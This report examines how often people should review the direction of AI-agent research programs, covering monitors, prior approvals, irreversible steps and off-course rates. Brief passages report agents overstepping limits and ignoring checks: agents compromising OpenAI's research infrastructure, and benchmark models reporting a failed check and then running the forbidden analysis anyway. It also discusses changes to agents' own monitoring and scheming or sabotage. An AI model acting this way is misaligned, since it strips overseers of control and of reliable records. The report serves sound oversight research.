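# Choosing how often humans review the direction of automated research programs

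## What a direction review is and why its timing matters

An automated research program is a sustained effort in which AI agents choose, run and interpret most of the experiments, toward a goal that people set. The agents are language models that can write code, start jobs on a computer cluster, read the results and continue without waiting for a person. A program can run for days or weeks while the people responsible for it check on it only occasionally. In a direction review, these people decide whether the program should continue as it is, turn to something else, narrow, expand or stop. The review interval is the amount of time, computing or results between direction reviews. A trigger is whatever prompts a review, such as a date, a sum of money spent, a number of finished experiments or a warning.

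There is little direct evidence on how long the interval between reviews should be. Few experiments vary how often humans review the same kind of program, so anyone setting a schedule must draw on measured runs of AI agents, the practices of human institutions that supervise research, and simple models of how mistakes accumulate. These sources aren't equally reliable, so how much to trust a proposed schedule depends partly on which of them it uses.

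### One cycle of research

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which its Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*, describes the work in enough detail to follow it through one turn.

People first set the goal by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. The rubric's floor was the weak supervisor's performance on its own, and its ceiling was the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. A method's score was the share of the gap between them that it recovered. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, a strong model that reached 75 under weak supervision would have recovered three quarters of the gap.

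The agent next forms a hypothesis. Suppose, as an invented example, that it proposes dropping the training examples on which the weak model is unsure. It trains the strong model on the rest, and the score rises. The agent now has to interpret the rise. The dropped examples may have had wrong labels, or they may simply have been the hard ones, in which case the method just selects easy questions. The agent settles on the first explanation, and its next hypothesis is a finer way of measuring how unsure the weak model is. If that explanation was wrong, the next experiment and the one after it will both build on the mistake.

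In the real project, the agents repeated this loop for 800 cumulative hours and recovered 97% of the gap. Two human researchers had recovered roughly 23% in about a week. But Anthropic added that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Nobody could have learned that from the score. Someone had to ask a question about direction, which was whether the small set-up still represented the problem people cared about.

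A program is off course when it pursues a line of work that the people responsible for it would change if they examined it. Because this definition depends on their judgment rather than on success, a failed experiment doesn't by itself mean the program is off course, since the experiment may have been worth running. A program can also be off course while its score rises every day.

### Approving, checking, reviewing

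People can look at a research program in three quite different ways.

People can approve or refuse an action before it happens, such as an agent deleting an old dataset. A prior approval is a rule, set by the responsible people, that a named kind of step always waits for a human decision, whatever the review schedule. Software now does most of this work for everyday steps. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports company figures showing that about 30,000 agents were active at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor examined every action before execution and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system checked transcripts afterward and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, and about 50 of those went to a human.

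Human reviewers can check a result. For example, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the original authors read and rejected both attempts.

Humans can also review a program's direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI development into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources, which is roughly what a direction review covers. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output.

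The distinction matters because a program can pass the first two kinds of check every day, with every action permissible and every number correct, and still be pursuing a question that stopped being worth asking a week ago. The monitor at Anthropic may be very good at catching an agent that tries to reach a system it shouldn't touch, but there would be no reason for it to block an agent that is refining a mistaken idea about training data.

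### Too rare and too frequent

Unreviewed work is everything the program has done, spent or built upon since the last direction review, so it grows with the interval between reviews. An error in this work can do more than waste time, because later work may depend on it. In the invented example above, a dozen later experiments, each otherwise sound, could rely on one misread score, and a reviewer who caught the mistake would have to work out which of them still count. An irreversible commitment is a step that a later review cannot undo without unacceptable expense, effort or harm, such as deleting the unfiltered data or publishing the finding.

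One reason not to review direction every day is that people who can judge research are scarce and busy. Anthropic warned in its June report that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not read code as fast as Claude writes it, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that this had already happened inside the company. That evidence concerns code review, which is a different job from judging a research direction, but the same senior people often do both. The amount of work to review is also growing. In October 2026 each researcher at OpenAI ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent labor per calendar day, or about 46 hours at eight hours per working day. That was eleven times the figure for May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Giving each agent-hour one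 minute of attention would take a researcher about 46 minutes a day, and a minute is too short to judge whether an idea is a dead end.

Reviews also interrupt the work. In a blocking review, the agents lose time because they stop and wait. Even when the agents keep running, a reviewer may end a line of work that looks bad at first but would later have looked good. A training run may produce nothing readable until it is nearly complete, and an impatient reviewer can drop an idea after a noisy first result when it needed three more tries.

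The reviewer may also be wrong. Anthropic examined 129 moments from real research sessions, between January and March 2026, in which a researcher had taken a detour that sent the session off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the human or the model had chosen better. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Anthropic picked these moments because the human choice had room for improvement, so the comparison gives little evidence about who steers better in general, and it relies on an AI's judgment. But it does show that competent people also send research off course, and more frequent reviews give them more chances to do so.

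One way to reduce the conflict is to let the agents continue while people read their work and step in only when they find a problem. Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, says this is possible in principle for automated alignment research. The agents no longer have to wait for a review, but people still have to do the reading and may still intervene badly.

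### How much companies delegate now

The figures on delegation that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 are all self-reported. The companies chose the measures, held the records, and used AI systems for some of the judging.

The most recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November follow-up to the September report. In October, agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautioned, according to Infobae, that part of the gain may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over. Researchers who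 learn what agents do well will delegate more of those tasks, which raises the success rate even if the agents don't improve.

The September report used a different measure. OpenAI found that over half of successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, while the October figure is the share of all such tasks that agents finished alone. Both can be true if, for example, 70% of tasks eventually succeed and people step in on half of those, which leaves 35% that agents finish alone. In September OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people direct and that can finish a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would take an experienced researcher several days.

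By Anthropic's measure, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" is level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of the task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or above, but none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5. The company based these shares on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It also acknowledged that the field has no standard method for such measurements and that having AI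 systems evaluate AI-generated work carries risk, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted.

There is little outside confirmation, and it concerns the speed of development rather than how much control over research direction people have handed over. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, as the blogger thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

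OpenAI's November report includes some researchers' accounts of who steered the work. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for long.

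These figures are less useful for setting a review schedule than the headlines suggest. A four-hour task is one step in a three-week program, and in these figures a researcher usually chose the step. The 35% does not measure how often a program stays on course. A failed task may waste an afternoon and leave the direction unchanged, and an agent that completes every task on its list may be working through the wrong list. The figures do show that agents now do substantial stretches of work between human checks, that these stretches are getting longer, and that agents need help with most of the longer tasks. Even apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported.

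### When the research is alignment research

Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Companies want to hand much of it to AI, and OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for building an automated researcher. At Anthropic, safety work used about 12% of the computing behind AI-driven research in one sample week of July, compared with about 6% for AI research and development as a whole.

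Carlsmith favors automating alignment research and thinks there is a real chance of doing it safely, but he worries about how to evaluate the work. Some work has a numerical score to improve. In Anthropic's recurring speed test, for example, Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Other alignment work resembles ordinary science, where experiments can show that an idea is wrong, and Carlsmith thinks humanity has a good record of judging that kind of work. Conceptual alignment research is harder to evaluate because the main test is people reading the argument and thinking about it, which he considers comparatively weak. Humans already disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

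Carlsmith argues that people judging a human colleague's research have more to go on than the text, because they often have good evidence that the colleague is honestly trying to do good research. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so reviewers rely more on judging the output. This is his answer to the objection that people have always judged such work by reading it, and that if they could not recognize a good answer, they could not find one unaided either. His argument concerns systems that are not scheming, and deliberate sabotage would be a further problem.

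Carlsmith's general argument about evaluation also has a consequence for the timing of reviews. When a program has a score, a wrong turn will often show up between reviews, as a plateau or a failed replication. A conceptual program may give no such sign, because each memo can follow sensibly from the one before while all of them rest on a mistaken assumption that everyone accepted early on. People will find that error only at a review, and they may miss it even then. Suppose reviews are weekly and a program goes off course at a random moment. If reviewers always notice at the next review, the average delay is three and a half days. If they have an independent 50% chance of noticing at each review, the average delay is ten and a half days. The real delay is probably longer, since a reviewer who found an assumption natural last week will probably find it natural this week.

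That is a reason to review conceptual work often, but Carlsmith also stresses that time is short. Making very capable systems safe may take a huge amount of research, which may have to happen fast, and humans are slow and scarce. A program that stops every two days for a philosopher to reread its premises could finish too late. Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical alignment work first, because experiments give feedback there, and using a great deal of that work to test and improve the methods for evaluating the rest.

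## Adding up the work and the irreversible steps between reviews

Suppose, using invented figures, that 40 agents work around the clock toward one research goal and each finishes an experiment every three hours, for a total of 320 experiments a day. The program spends $10,000 a day on the agents' use of language models and the computing for their experiments, or about $31 per experiment. The people responsible can give the program a total of 60 hours a week, and one direction review takes 10 person-hours and costs $2,000.

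The reviewers can't read every experiment. They have 60 hours a week, and reading one day's output at ten minutes per experiment would take 53 hours. Direction reviews take ten hours each, so holding one a day would take 70 hours a week, more than they have. A weekly review would have to cover 2,240 experiments, which leaves 16 seconds for each.

Ten minutes may also be too little. The team at AI as Normal Technology gave agents six days on each of two research questions, then spent over a hundred hours analyzing the logs, or more than eight hours for each day the agents ran. The team wanted to explain why both attempts failed, which probably takes longer than deciding whether a program should continue, but there are few other measurements of how long it takes to read the logs.

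### How the example compares with real programs

One six-week deployment of a multi-agent research system ran more than 200 proposals and experiments, roughly five a day, while the example program finishes 200 experiments in 15 hours. In a ten-hour weekly review, reviewers could spend about 18 minutes on each item from the slower system, so a weekly schedule that works well for that system could be nearly useless for the example program.

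The example's $10,000 budget is within the range that individual researchers now use. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Both figures are at list prices, the rates outside developers pay, and cover only the agents' model usage, while the example's budget also pays for experiments. By mid-October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than 10% ran at least sixteen, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

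Larger fleets exist. Tom's Hardware reported that Peter Steinberger, the developer of the open-source project OpenClaw, and two colleagues ran about 100 coding agents that used $1.3 million of OpenAI's models in 30 days. That is about $435 per agent per day, compared with $250 in the example. Those agents mostly checked and repaired code, so the comparison covers only cost, not how much research such a fleet could do.

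Spending also changes quickly. In mid-August the median OpenAI researcher's AI usage was a little over $600 a day. TechRadar reported that it had reached $1,500 by September, and a month later it was $2,400. A weekly review of that researcher's agents would have covered about $4,200 of usage in August and $16,800 in October. Some of the increase may reflect more expensive models or longer conversations rather than more experiments, so people should recalculate both spending and the number of experiments at each review.

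### Counting what rests on an unchecked choice

To measure unreviewed work, the people responsible can count finished experiments from the job logs and money spent from the billing records, restarting both counts after each direction review. These totals are easy to collect, but two weeks with identical totals can carry very different risks. In one week, the agents may test hundreds of unrelated ideas, so a mistake spoils only one experiment. In another, most experiments may rely on one early decision to filter the data, as in the earlier case of the dropped training examples, so a mistake in that decision could spoil most of the week's work.

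So the most important count is how many later experiments rest on a choice that no person has examined. It takes four steps:

1. Have the agents record, with every experiment, the earlier choices and findings on which it relies.
2. Mark each choice that a person has examined.
3. For each unmarked choice, count all the experiments that rely on it, directly or through other experiments, and add up what they cost.
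4. Sort the unmarked choices by that cost and begin the review with the largest.

Suppose that 1,500 of the week's 2,240 experiments use the filtered data and 30 use an unusual learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments to a model during training. About $47,000 of work depends on the filter and less than $1,000 on the learning rate, though each choice may appear as a single line in the logs.

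Some research systems already keep a record of this kind. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that records how each step of its work leads to the next, from the research problem to a gap in earlier work, a hypothesis, experiments, findings and claims. When an inspection finds a weak item, the system redoes it and everything that depends on it. About 38% of the system's claims had adequate support, against 27% for the better of two other automated research systems running on the same language model. Most of its claims still lacked adequate support, so people would still have to judge the work.

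The record can also grow too large to read. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes a system for research on cause and effect in which a typical finished result has about a hundred statements, each with its own review status, and a few hundred links between them. One person could inspect a hundred statements in a long day. A program that finishes 320 experiments a day would produce too much for that person to inspect, so it needs the sorting in step 4.

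The counts are only as accurate as the links that agents record. *AutoResearch* (2026), which tests a ledger of research claims and their evidence, does not establish how often real agents register the right dependencies. Its tests also did not measure whether two people would agree on which links are essential. Its ledger has no links from decisions to claims, which are the ones a direction review needs most. As an easy precaution, reviewers can pick a few recent experiments at random, trace what each one relied on, and count the links the agents missed.

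A choice approved by another agent should also count as examined only if that agent had some independent way to find it wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a paper on auditing research agents, points out that an AI reviewer often works from the same evidence as the agent that wrote the report. Such a reviewer can confirm that the conclusions follow from the evidence and still miss that the plan answers the wrong question.

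Long intervals are also worse than the totals suggest, because later experiments depend on earlier choices. In a worst case, the agents make one important choice every morning and all their later experiments rely on it. On the seventh day after a review, each experiment relies on seven unreviewed choices. Counting each experiment once for every unreviewed choice it relies on gives a total of 320 × T × (T + 1) / 2 after T days. The table compares this total with the simpler measures.

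| Days between reviews | Experiments | Spending | Time per experiment in a 10-hour review | Links to unexamined choices, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | $10,000 | 113 seconds | 320 |
| 3 | 960 | $30,000 | 38 seconds | 1,920 |
| 7 | 2,240 | $70,000 | 16 seconds | 8,960 |
| 14 | 4,480 | $140,000 | 8 seconds | 33,600 |
| 28 | 8,960 | $280,000 | 4 seconds | 129,920 |

Lengthening the review interval from one week to two doubles the experiments and the money spent between reviews but nearly quadruples the links. If the agents instead spread their work over unrelated ideas, the links would only double. Real programs fall between these two cases, and any formula for the review interval has to be based on one pattern of growth or the other.

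The two six-day runs at AI as Normal Technology were close to the worst case. In both, the agent gave up its most ambitious research targets within the first day and didn't fundamentally change its approach afterward, so most of the work depended on decisions made that day.

### Steps that a later review cannot undo

Unreviewed work can be expensive and still leave the reviewers free to change course. Other steps take that freedom away, wholly or in part.

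A step with an "undo" command may still be irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly: the earlier state was recorded in full, the responsible party can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. They sort agents' actions into five classes, from actions that only read information to deliberate disclosure to outsiders. One class in between covers changes that leave behind a limited difference that the responsible party accepts.

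The experiments also show that undoing a step can become harmful as time passes. Restoring a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited erased the later edits. Removing a table that an agent had added to a database made the database look as it had before, but could also erase a row that someone had added in the meantime. A research program adds later work every hour, so a step that is easy to reverse on Tuesday may be hard to reverse without losing work by the following Monday.

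*POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for screening agents' actions, goes further and scores reversibility by degree. An action that can be undone exactly gets the full score, and one whose remedy loses 30% of the value gets 70% of the full score. An action that people can undo only until a deadline gets the full score before the deadline and zero after it. Actions that use something up for good, or that affect outsiders, get zero. Under the deadline rule, whether an action is reversible can depend on how often people review. If a storage service keeps deleted files for three days, a deletion is reversible under daily review and may be permanent under weekly review.

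**Computing already spent** cannot be recovered. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change plans midway, treats both elapsed time and tokens, the units in which companies charge for language models, as sunk costs. But the maximum loss is known in advance. If a week's work is wasted, the example program loses $70,000 and seven days, or less if some of the code, data or negative results remain useful.

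**Deleted data** is recoverable if someone kept a copy. Waghmare and Sufi require the system to confirm that the copy exists before deleting the data, and otherwise to treat the deletion as if there were no copy. If there is a copy, the cost is that of storing it. If there isn't, people must generate or collect the data again, which may be merely expensive for a synthetic dataset but impossible for a record of a one-time event.

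**Contaminated test sets** are harder to notice. A test set gives an unbiased score only if the program doesn't use it to choose between methods. Suppose the agents try 320 equally good variants in a day, and chance varies their scores with a standard deviation of one point. The best variant will then score nearly three points above its true quality, and agents that keep it will build on an improvement that doesn't exist. The bias builds up over many uses, so approving each use separately wouldn't prevent it. People can instead limit the number of uses, or hold back a second test set that the agents cannot reach. Replacing a contaminated set means collecting new data and rerunning the leading methods on it, because scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

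**Published results** can be only partly corrected. A correction or retraction reaches some readers, but others may already have built on the finding. The harm falls largely on people outside the program, so the program's own records will understate it.

Whether a **released model** can be withdrawn depends on how it was released. A company that runs the model on its own computers can cut off access, although its users lose something they relied on. After it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall the copies other people have.

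**Actions on outside systems** include sending messages, making payments, opening accounts and changing other people's files. Some can be remedied, for example with a refund, but often only if the other party cooperates. Breaking into a computer has no real remedy, and responding to the break-in can also disrupt research. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down the service in which its training ran after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions, and one kind of training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their procedures.

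Changes to the agents' own training or monitoring can have lasting effects even when they look reversible. An engineer can reload a saved earlier version of a model or switch a disabled log back on, but the results that the altered agents produced remain in the program, and the activity that went unlogged is still missing from the record. Such a change can therefore weaken the review that people were relying on to catch it.

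Such steps seem to be rare among agents' actions overall. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million individual actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73%. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see how the actions fitted together into longer projects. Even a rate of 0.8% could produce many irreversible actions. If each experiment in the example took 50 actions, the program would take 16,000 a day, and 128 of them would be irreversible at that rate. The true figure for a research program could be much lower or higher, because Anthropic's irreversible actions included ordinary ones such as emailing a customer.

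### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the basic argument for delaying an irreversible step in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if preserved. Development permanently rules out preservation, while waiting leaves both possible. They showed that keeping the choice open until more is known has a value, now called option value, even to someone who doesn't mind risk. The same year, Claude Henry showed in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

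A small calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose an irreversible step gains 100 if it is right, which has a 60% chance, and loses 120 if it is wrong. Acting now is worth

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.

That is positive, so acting now is better than never acting. But if the planner can first learn whether the step is right, they will take it only when it is. Learning first is then worth 0.6 × 100 = 60, minus the loss from the delay, so it is better than acting now if that loss is less than 48.

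The 48 is the 40% chance of being wrong multiplied by the loss of 120. In general, if p is the chance that the step is right, L the loss when it is wrong and c the cost of delay, then learning first is better than acting now when

(1 − p) × L > c.

The size of the gain doesn't affect the choice between acting now and learning first, because the planner collects it either way when the step is right. Any part of the gain lost to the delay, for example because a rival publishes first, belongs in c. If acting now would lose money on average, the planner should instead compare learning first with doing nothing, and that comparison does depend on the size of the gain.

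The calculation assumes that the planner can learn the answer without taking the step. This is often realistic for a publication, since another team can try to reproduce the result first. It is less realistic for an experiment meant to test whether an idea works at full scale. Waiting a week before such an experiment may teach the planner nothing unless someone uses the week to run a smaller version.

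### When approval beforehand beats a review afterward

Real reviewers also make mistakes, and a later review can sometimes recover part of a loss. Let b be the chance that a reviewer recognizes a wrong step beforehand, and a the chance that a reviewer recognizes it afterward. Let r be the share of the loss that people can recover once they have recognized it. With prior approval, the expected loss from wrong steps is (1 − p) × L × (1 − b). With a later review it is (1 − p) × L × (1 − a × r). Prior approval is therefore better when

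(1 − p) × L × (b − a × r) > c,

where c now includes the reviewer's time as well as the delay.

Suppose a reviewer recognizes 60% of wrong steps beforehand and 90% once the results are in. With the earlier figures, (1 − p) × L is 48. If none of the loss is recoverable, prior approval saves 28.8 more than a later review, before subtracting the burden of approval. If half is recoverable, it saves 7.2 more. If more than two thirds is recoverable, a later review does better even if approval is no burden, because the reviewer will know more by then.

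If a reviewer refuses one in ten good steps, the program also loses 0.6 × 0.1 × 100, or 6, which nearly cancels the benefit in the half-recoverable case. A later reviewer can mistakenly reverse good steps too, so the 6 slightly overstates the difference.

Changes to monitoring make later review less effective even when people can reverse them completely. Without logs, the chance of recognizing the problem afterward (a) may fall close to zero, and reviewers can't undo damage they don't notice.

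The cost of waiting depends on how many agents wait. In the example, an agent costs about $10 an hour and a reviewer costs $200 an hour. If one agent pauses for 12 hours while a reviewer spends an hour on its request, the total is about $325. If all 40 agents stop for the same 12 hours, it is $5,200. Assuming for simplicity that the reviewer never errs, the $325 pause is worthwhile for a step with a 40% chance of being wrong if the unrecoverable loss is more than about $800. At a 2% chance of being wrong, the loss would have to exceed about $16,000. The same reasoning can justify a hold before a large training run, whose cost people can estimate before it starts.

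Agents that are waiting may find other useful work, which further reduces the loss from the delay. In August, OpenAI restricted experiments with GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments. The following week, its computing for models of that class in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, but increased computing for other models made up about 85% of the drop. This was a security restriction on a whole model, so it doesn't directly measure the loss from a one-day approval. It does suggest that valuing held computing at its full price will often overstate the loss.

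The reviewers' time is a tighter limit. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs of agents on other kinds of task and counted how often their rules would have required a person's approval. On 1,209 runs with no attack, the rules would have produced about 1.6 approval requests per run on average. If every experiment in the example produced as many, people would get about 500 requests a day, which would take almost 17 hours to answer at two minutes each.

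People don't seem to sustain that kind of approval anyway. In Anthropic's study, newer users of its coding agent let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had apparently moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is sensible for code that a programmer can change back, but it doesn't protect against a step that finishes before anyone can interrupt.

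The list of steps that need prior approval has to be short. If direction reviews take 10 of the week's 60 hours and checks of individual results take 30, the remaining 20 hours allow about 20 careful approvals among 2,240 experiments. Reviewers can reserve these for the steps with the largest expected unrecoverable loss per hour of review. Publication, release of model weights and changes to monitoring are likely to be near the top. Deletion can come off the list if the system always keeps a copy for longer than the review interval, but it may have to go back on if the interval gets longer.

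Software outside the agents has to enforce the list. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 AI models would stop when their own results showed they should. The tasks came from industrial quality control, where, for example, an unreliable measuring instrument invalidates every later analysis of its readings. The benchmark paired cases that differed only in their data, so that continuing was right in one and wrong in the other. The models chose correctly in 92% of the cases where they should continue and 19% of those where they should not. In 174 of the errors, the model correctly reported the failed check and then ran the forbidden analysis anyway.

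Human experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that they acted on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where the agent should have stopped, with a range of 31% to 61%. Telling the models they were allowed to stop helped, but 12 of the 13 still stopped correctly less than half the time. The best performer's rate of correctly stopping rose from 23% to 79%, but its rate of correctly continuing fell from 82% to 67%.

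## Estimating how soon a research run goes off course

A wrong turn costs more the sooner it happens after a review. In the example program, a wrong turn an hour before the weekly review wastes about $400, and one an hour after the previous review wastes nearly $70,000. Anyone choosing a review interval therefore needs to estimate the off-course rate, which is how often an on-course program goes off course per day of running. At a rate of 0.1, a program that starts on course stays on course for ten days on average.

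No published study seems to have measured how quickly automated research runs go off course. But researchers have documented a few long runs closely enough for an outsider to judge roughly when each went wrong, and people can do the same with records of their own runs.

### Ten weeks on one design problem

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) made an AI agent the only researcher on a project to improve an image-recognition model. Unlike the usual designs, the model could not compare different parts of an image directly, so the agent had no standard recipe to copy. Over about ten weeks, it submitted roughly 150 jobs and used about 2,400 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor). It changed one thing at a time, trained the model, and kept the change only if accuracy improved. People wrote the brief, repaired technical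 faults and decided when to start a new phase, while the agent chose every experiment.

The first phase had 42 experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. Nine of the first 13 improved the model, raising its accuracy from 69.67% to 94.11%. Only six of the next 29 did, and together they added about one percentage point. After experiment 42, people changed what the agent could do and what the brief asked for. The program was off course by then in the sense that the people responsible changed its line of work, but it may have gone off course much earlier.

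Suppose an agent had to call a human whenever two or fewer of its last ten experiments had succeeded. The first call it would have made is one estimate of when the run went off course. Safdar and Saadeldin list the outcome of every experiment, so anyone can apply this rule to their results.

| Experiments | Successes | Accuracy at the end | What the rule would have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 9 of 13 | 94.11% | No call |
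| 14–20 | 0 of 7 | 94.11% | Called a human after experiment 19 |
| 21–30 | 6 of 10 | 95.10% | Withdrawn the call after experiment 25 |
| 31–42 | 0 of 12 | 95.10% | Called again after experiment 37 |

The first call would have come 23 experiments before people stepped in. At the run's median of about 2.5 hours per experiment, that is about 58 hours of training, plus the time jobs waited for a free processor. But this call was arguably too early, because all six of the later successes came between experiments 21 and 30. Experiment 21 alone, in which the agent stopped blending training pictures together, added 0.68 points, and a reviewer who abandoned this line of work after experiment 19 might have missed that gain. The second call, five experiments before the actual change, looks better, but only because we know how the rest of the phase went.

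The answer also depends on what counts as a success. Experiment 30 raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, or one picture in the 10,000-picture test set, and Safdar and Saadeldin did not repeat every accepted experiment to rule out luck. If only gains of at least 0.1 points count, the rule still signals after experiment 19, but the signal stops after experiment 27 and returns after experiment 31.

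People spent one to two hours a day watching for technical failures while the agent was active, which is a different job from judging whether the experiments were still worth running.

The agent sometimes noticed the problem itself. In the final phase, on the much larger ImageNet collection, it found two improvements in 18 attempts. After the second, it tried five variations on the same idea, all of which failed. During this stretch it repeatedly wrote in its log that it should change approach. At one point it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next experiment was another variation. When it finally tried something different, that failed too, and the team ended the project.

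In this phase, the two-in-ten rule would have called for human review as soon as ten results were in, and at every point after that. The low success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent was off course throughout or improvements are just much harder to find on ImageNet.

This evidence comes from one run of one agent on one problem, so it can't show whether a second run of the same agent would have stalled at all. After experiment 42, the agent gained access to published papers and permission to edit the model's code, and at the same time its brief began to encourage new mechanisms. Eight of the next 21 experiments succeeded, but nobody can tell which change helped.

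Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the workflow. The agent kept a change only if it beat the current best model, so it could not return to an earlier version or combine two ideas that had failed separately. They also saw the agent retreat to small changes after a bold idea failed, even when the workflow left it free to try another bold one. If they are right, the off-course rate depends on both the agent and its workflow, and a team that changes either one should estimate the rate again.

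### Two runs that settled within hours

The six-day runs that AI as Normal Technology described went wrong much sooner. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report when in the full paper on those runs, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had graphics processors for experiments and $3,000 to spend on the model. One research problem was to find out whether people can separate and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become unreliable on new data.

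Earlier pilot runs had committed to an approach too quickly, so the team told the agents to explore for longer before writing, but this didn't work. The agent studying personality traits planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, saw some basic positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. The agent working on the detector rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result.

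The agents' opening ideas were reasonable, and the original authors found them similar to their own early approaches. The agents went wrong when they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and took the failures as conclusive. They tried their most ambitious ideas first, so a series of weak tests left them with the least interesting one.

AI reviewers criticized the drafts, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they never started over. The original authors scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

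In a repeat of the detector question, a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed many of the same failings, but it ran out of money instead of leaving some unspent. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different ideas, which left little for testing the one it chose.

The results of these runs may not generalize. There were only five runs, counting two pilots, on two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The task required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure, which may have pushed them toward a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and that this could have affected how they read the logs. Newer models may also go longer before settling on a poor approach.

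Still, a weekly review would have missed both wrong turns. Even a review at the end of the first day would have come after each agent made its main choice, but with five days left to reverse it.

### Changing direction too soon

These agents dropped good ideas too quickly and stuck with bad ones for too long. Human reviewers can also drop good ideas too quickly, and there is some evidence of the harm this does.

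Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested Station, a simulated research community of six AI agents that choose their own topics, run experiments and publish papers for each other. Du and Chung gave the agents the main question of a published AI paper, withheld its findings, cut off their internet access and counted how many of the findings they rediscovered. A run lasted 300 ticks, and each agent took one turn per tick.

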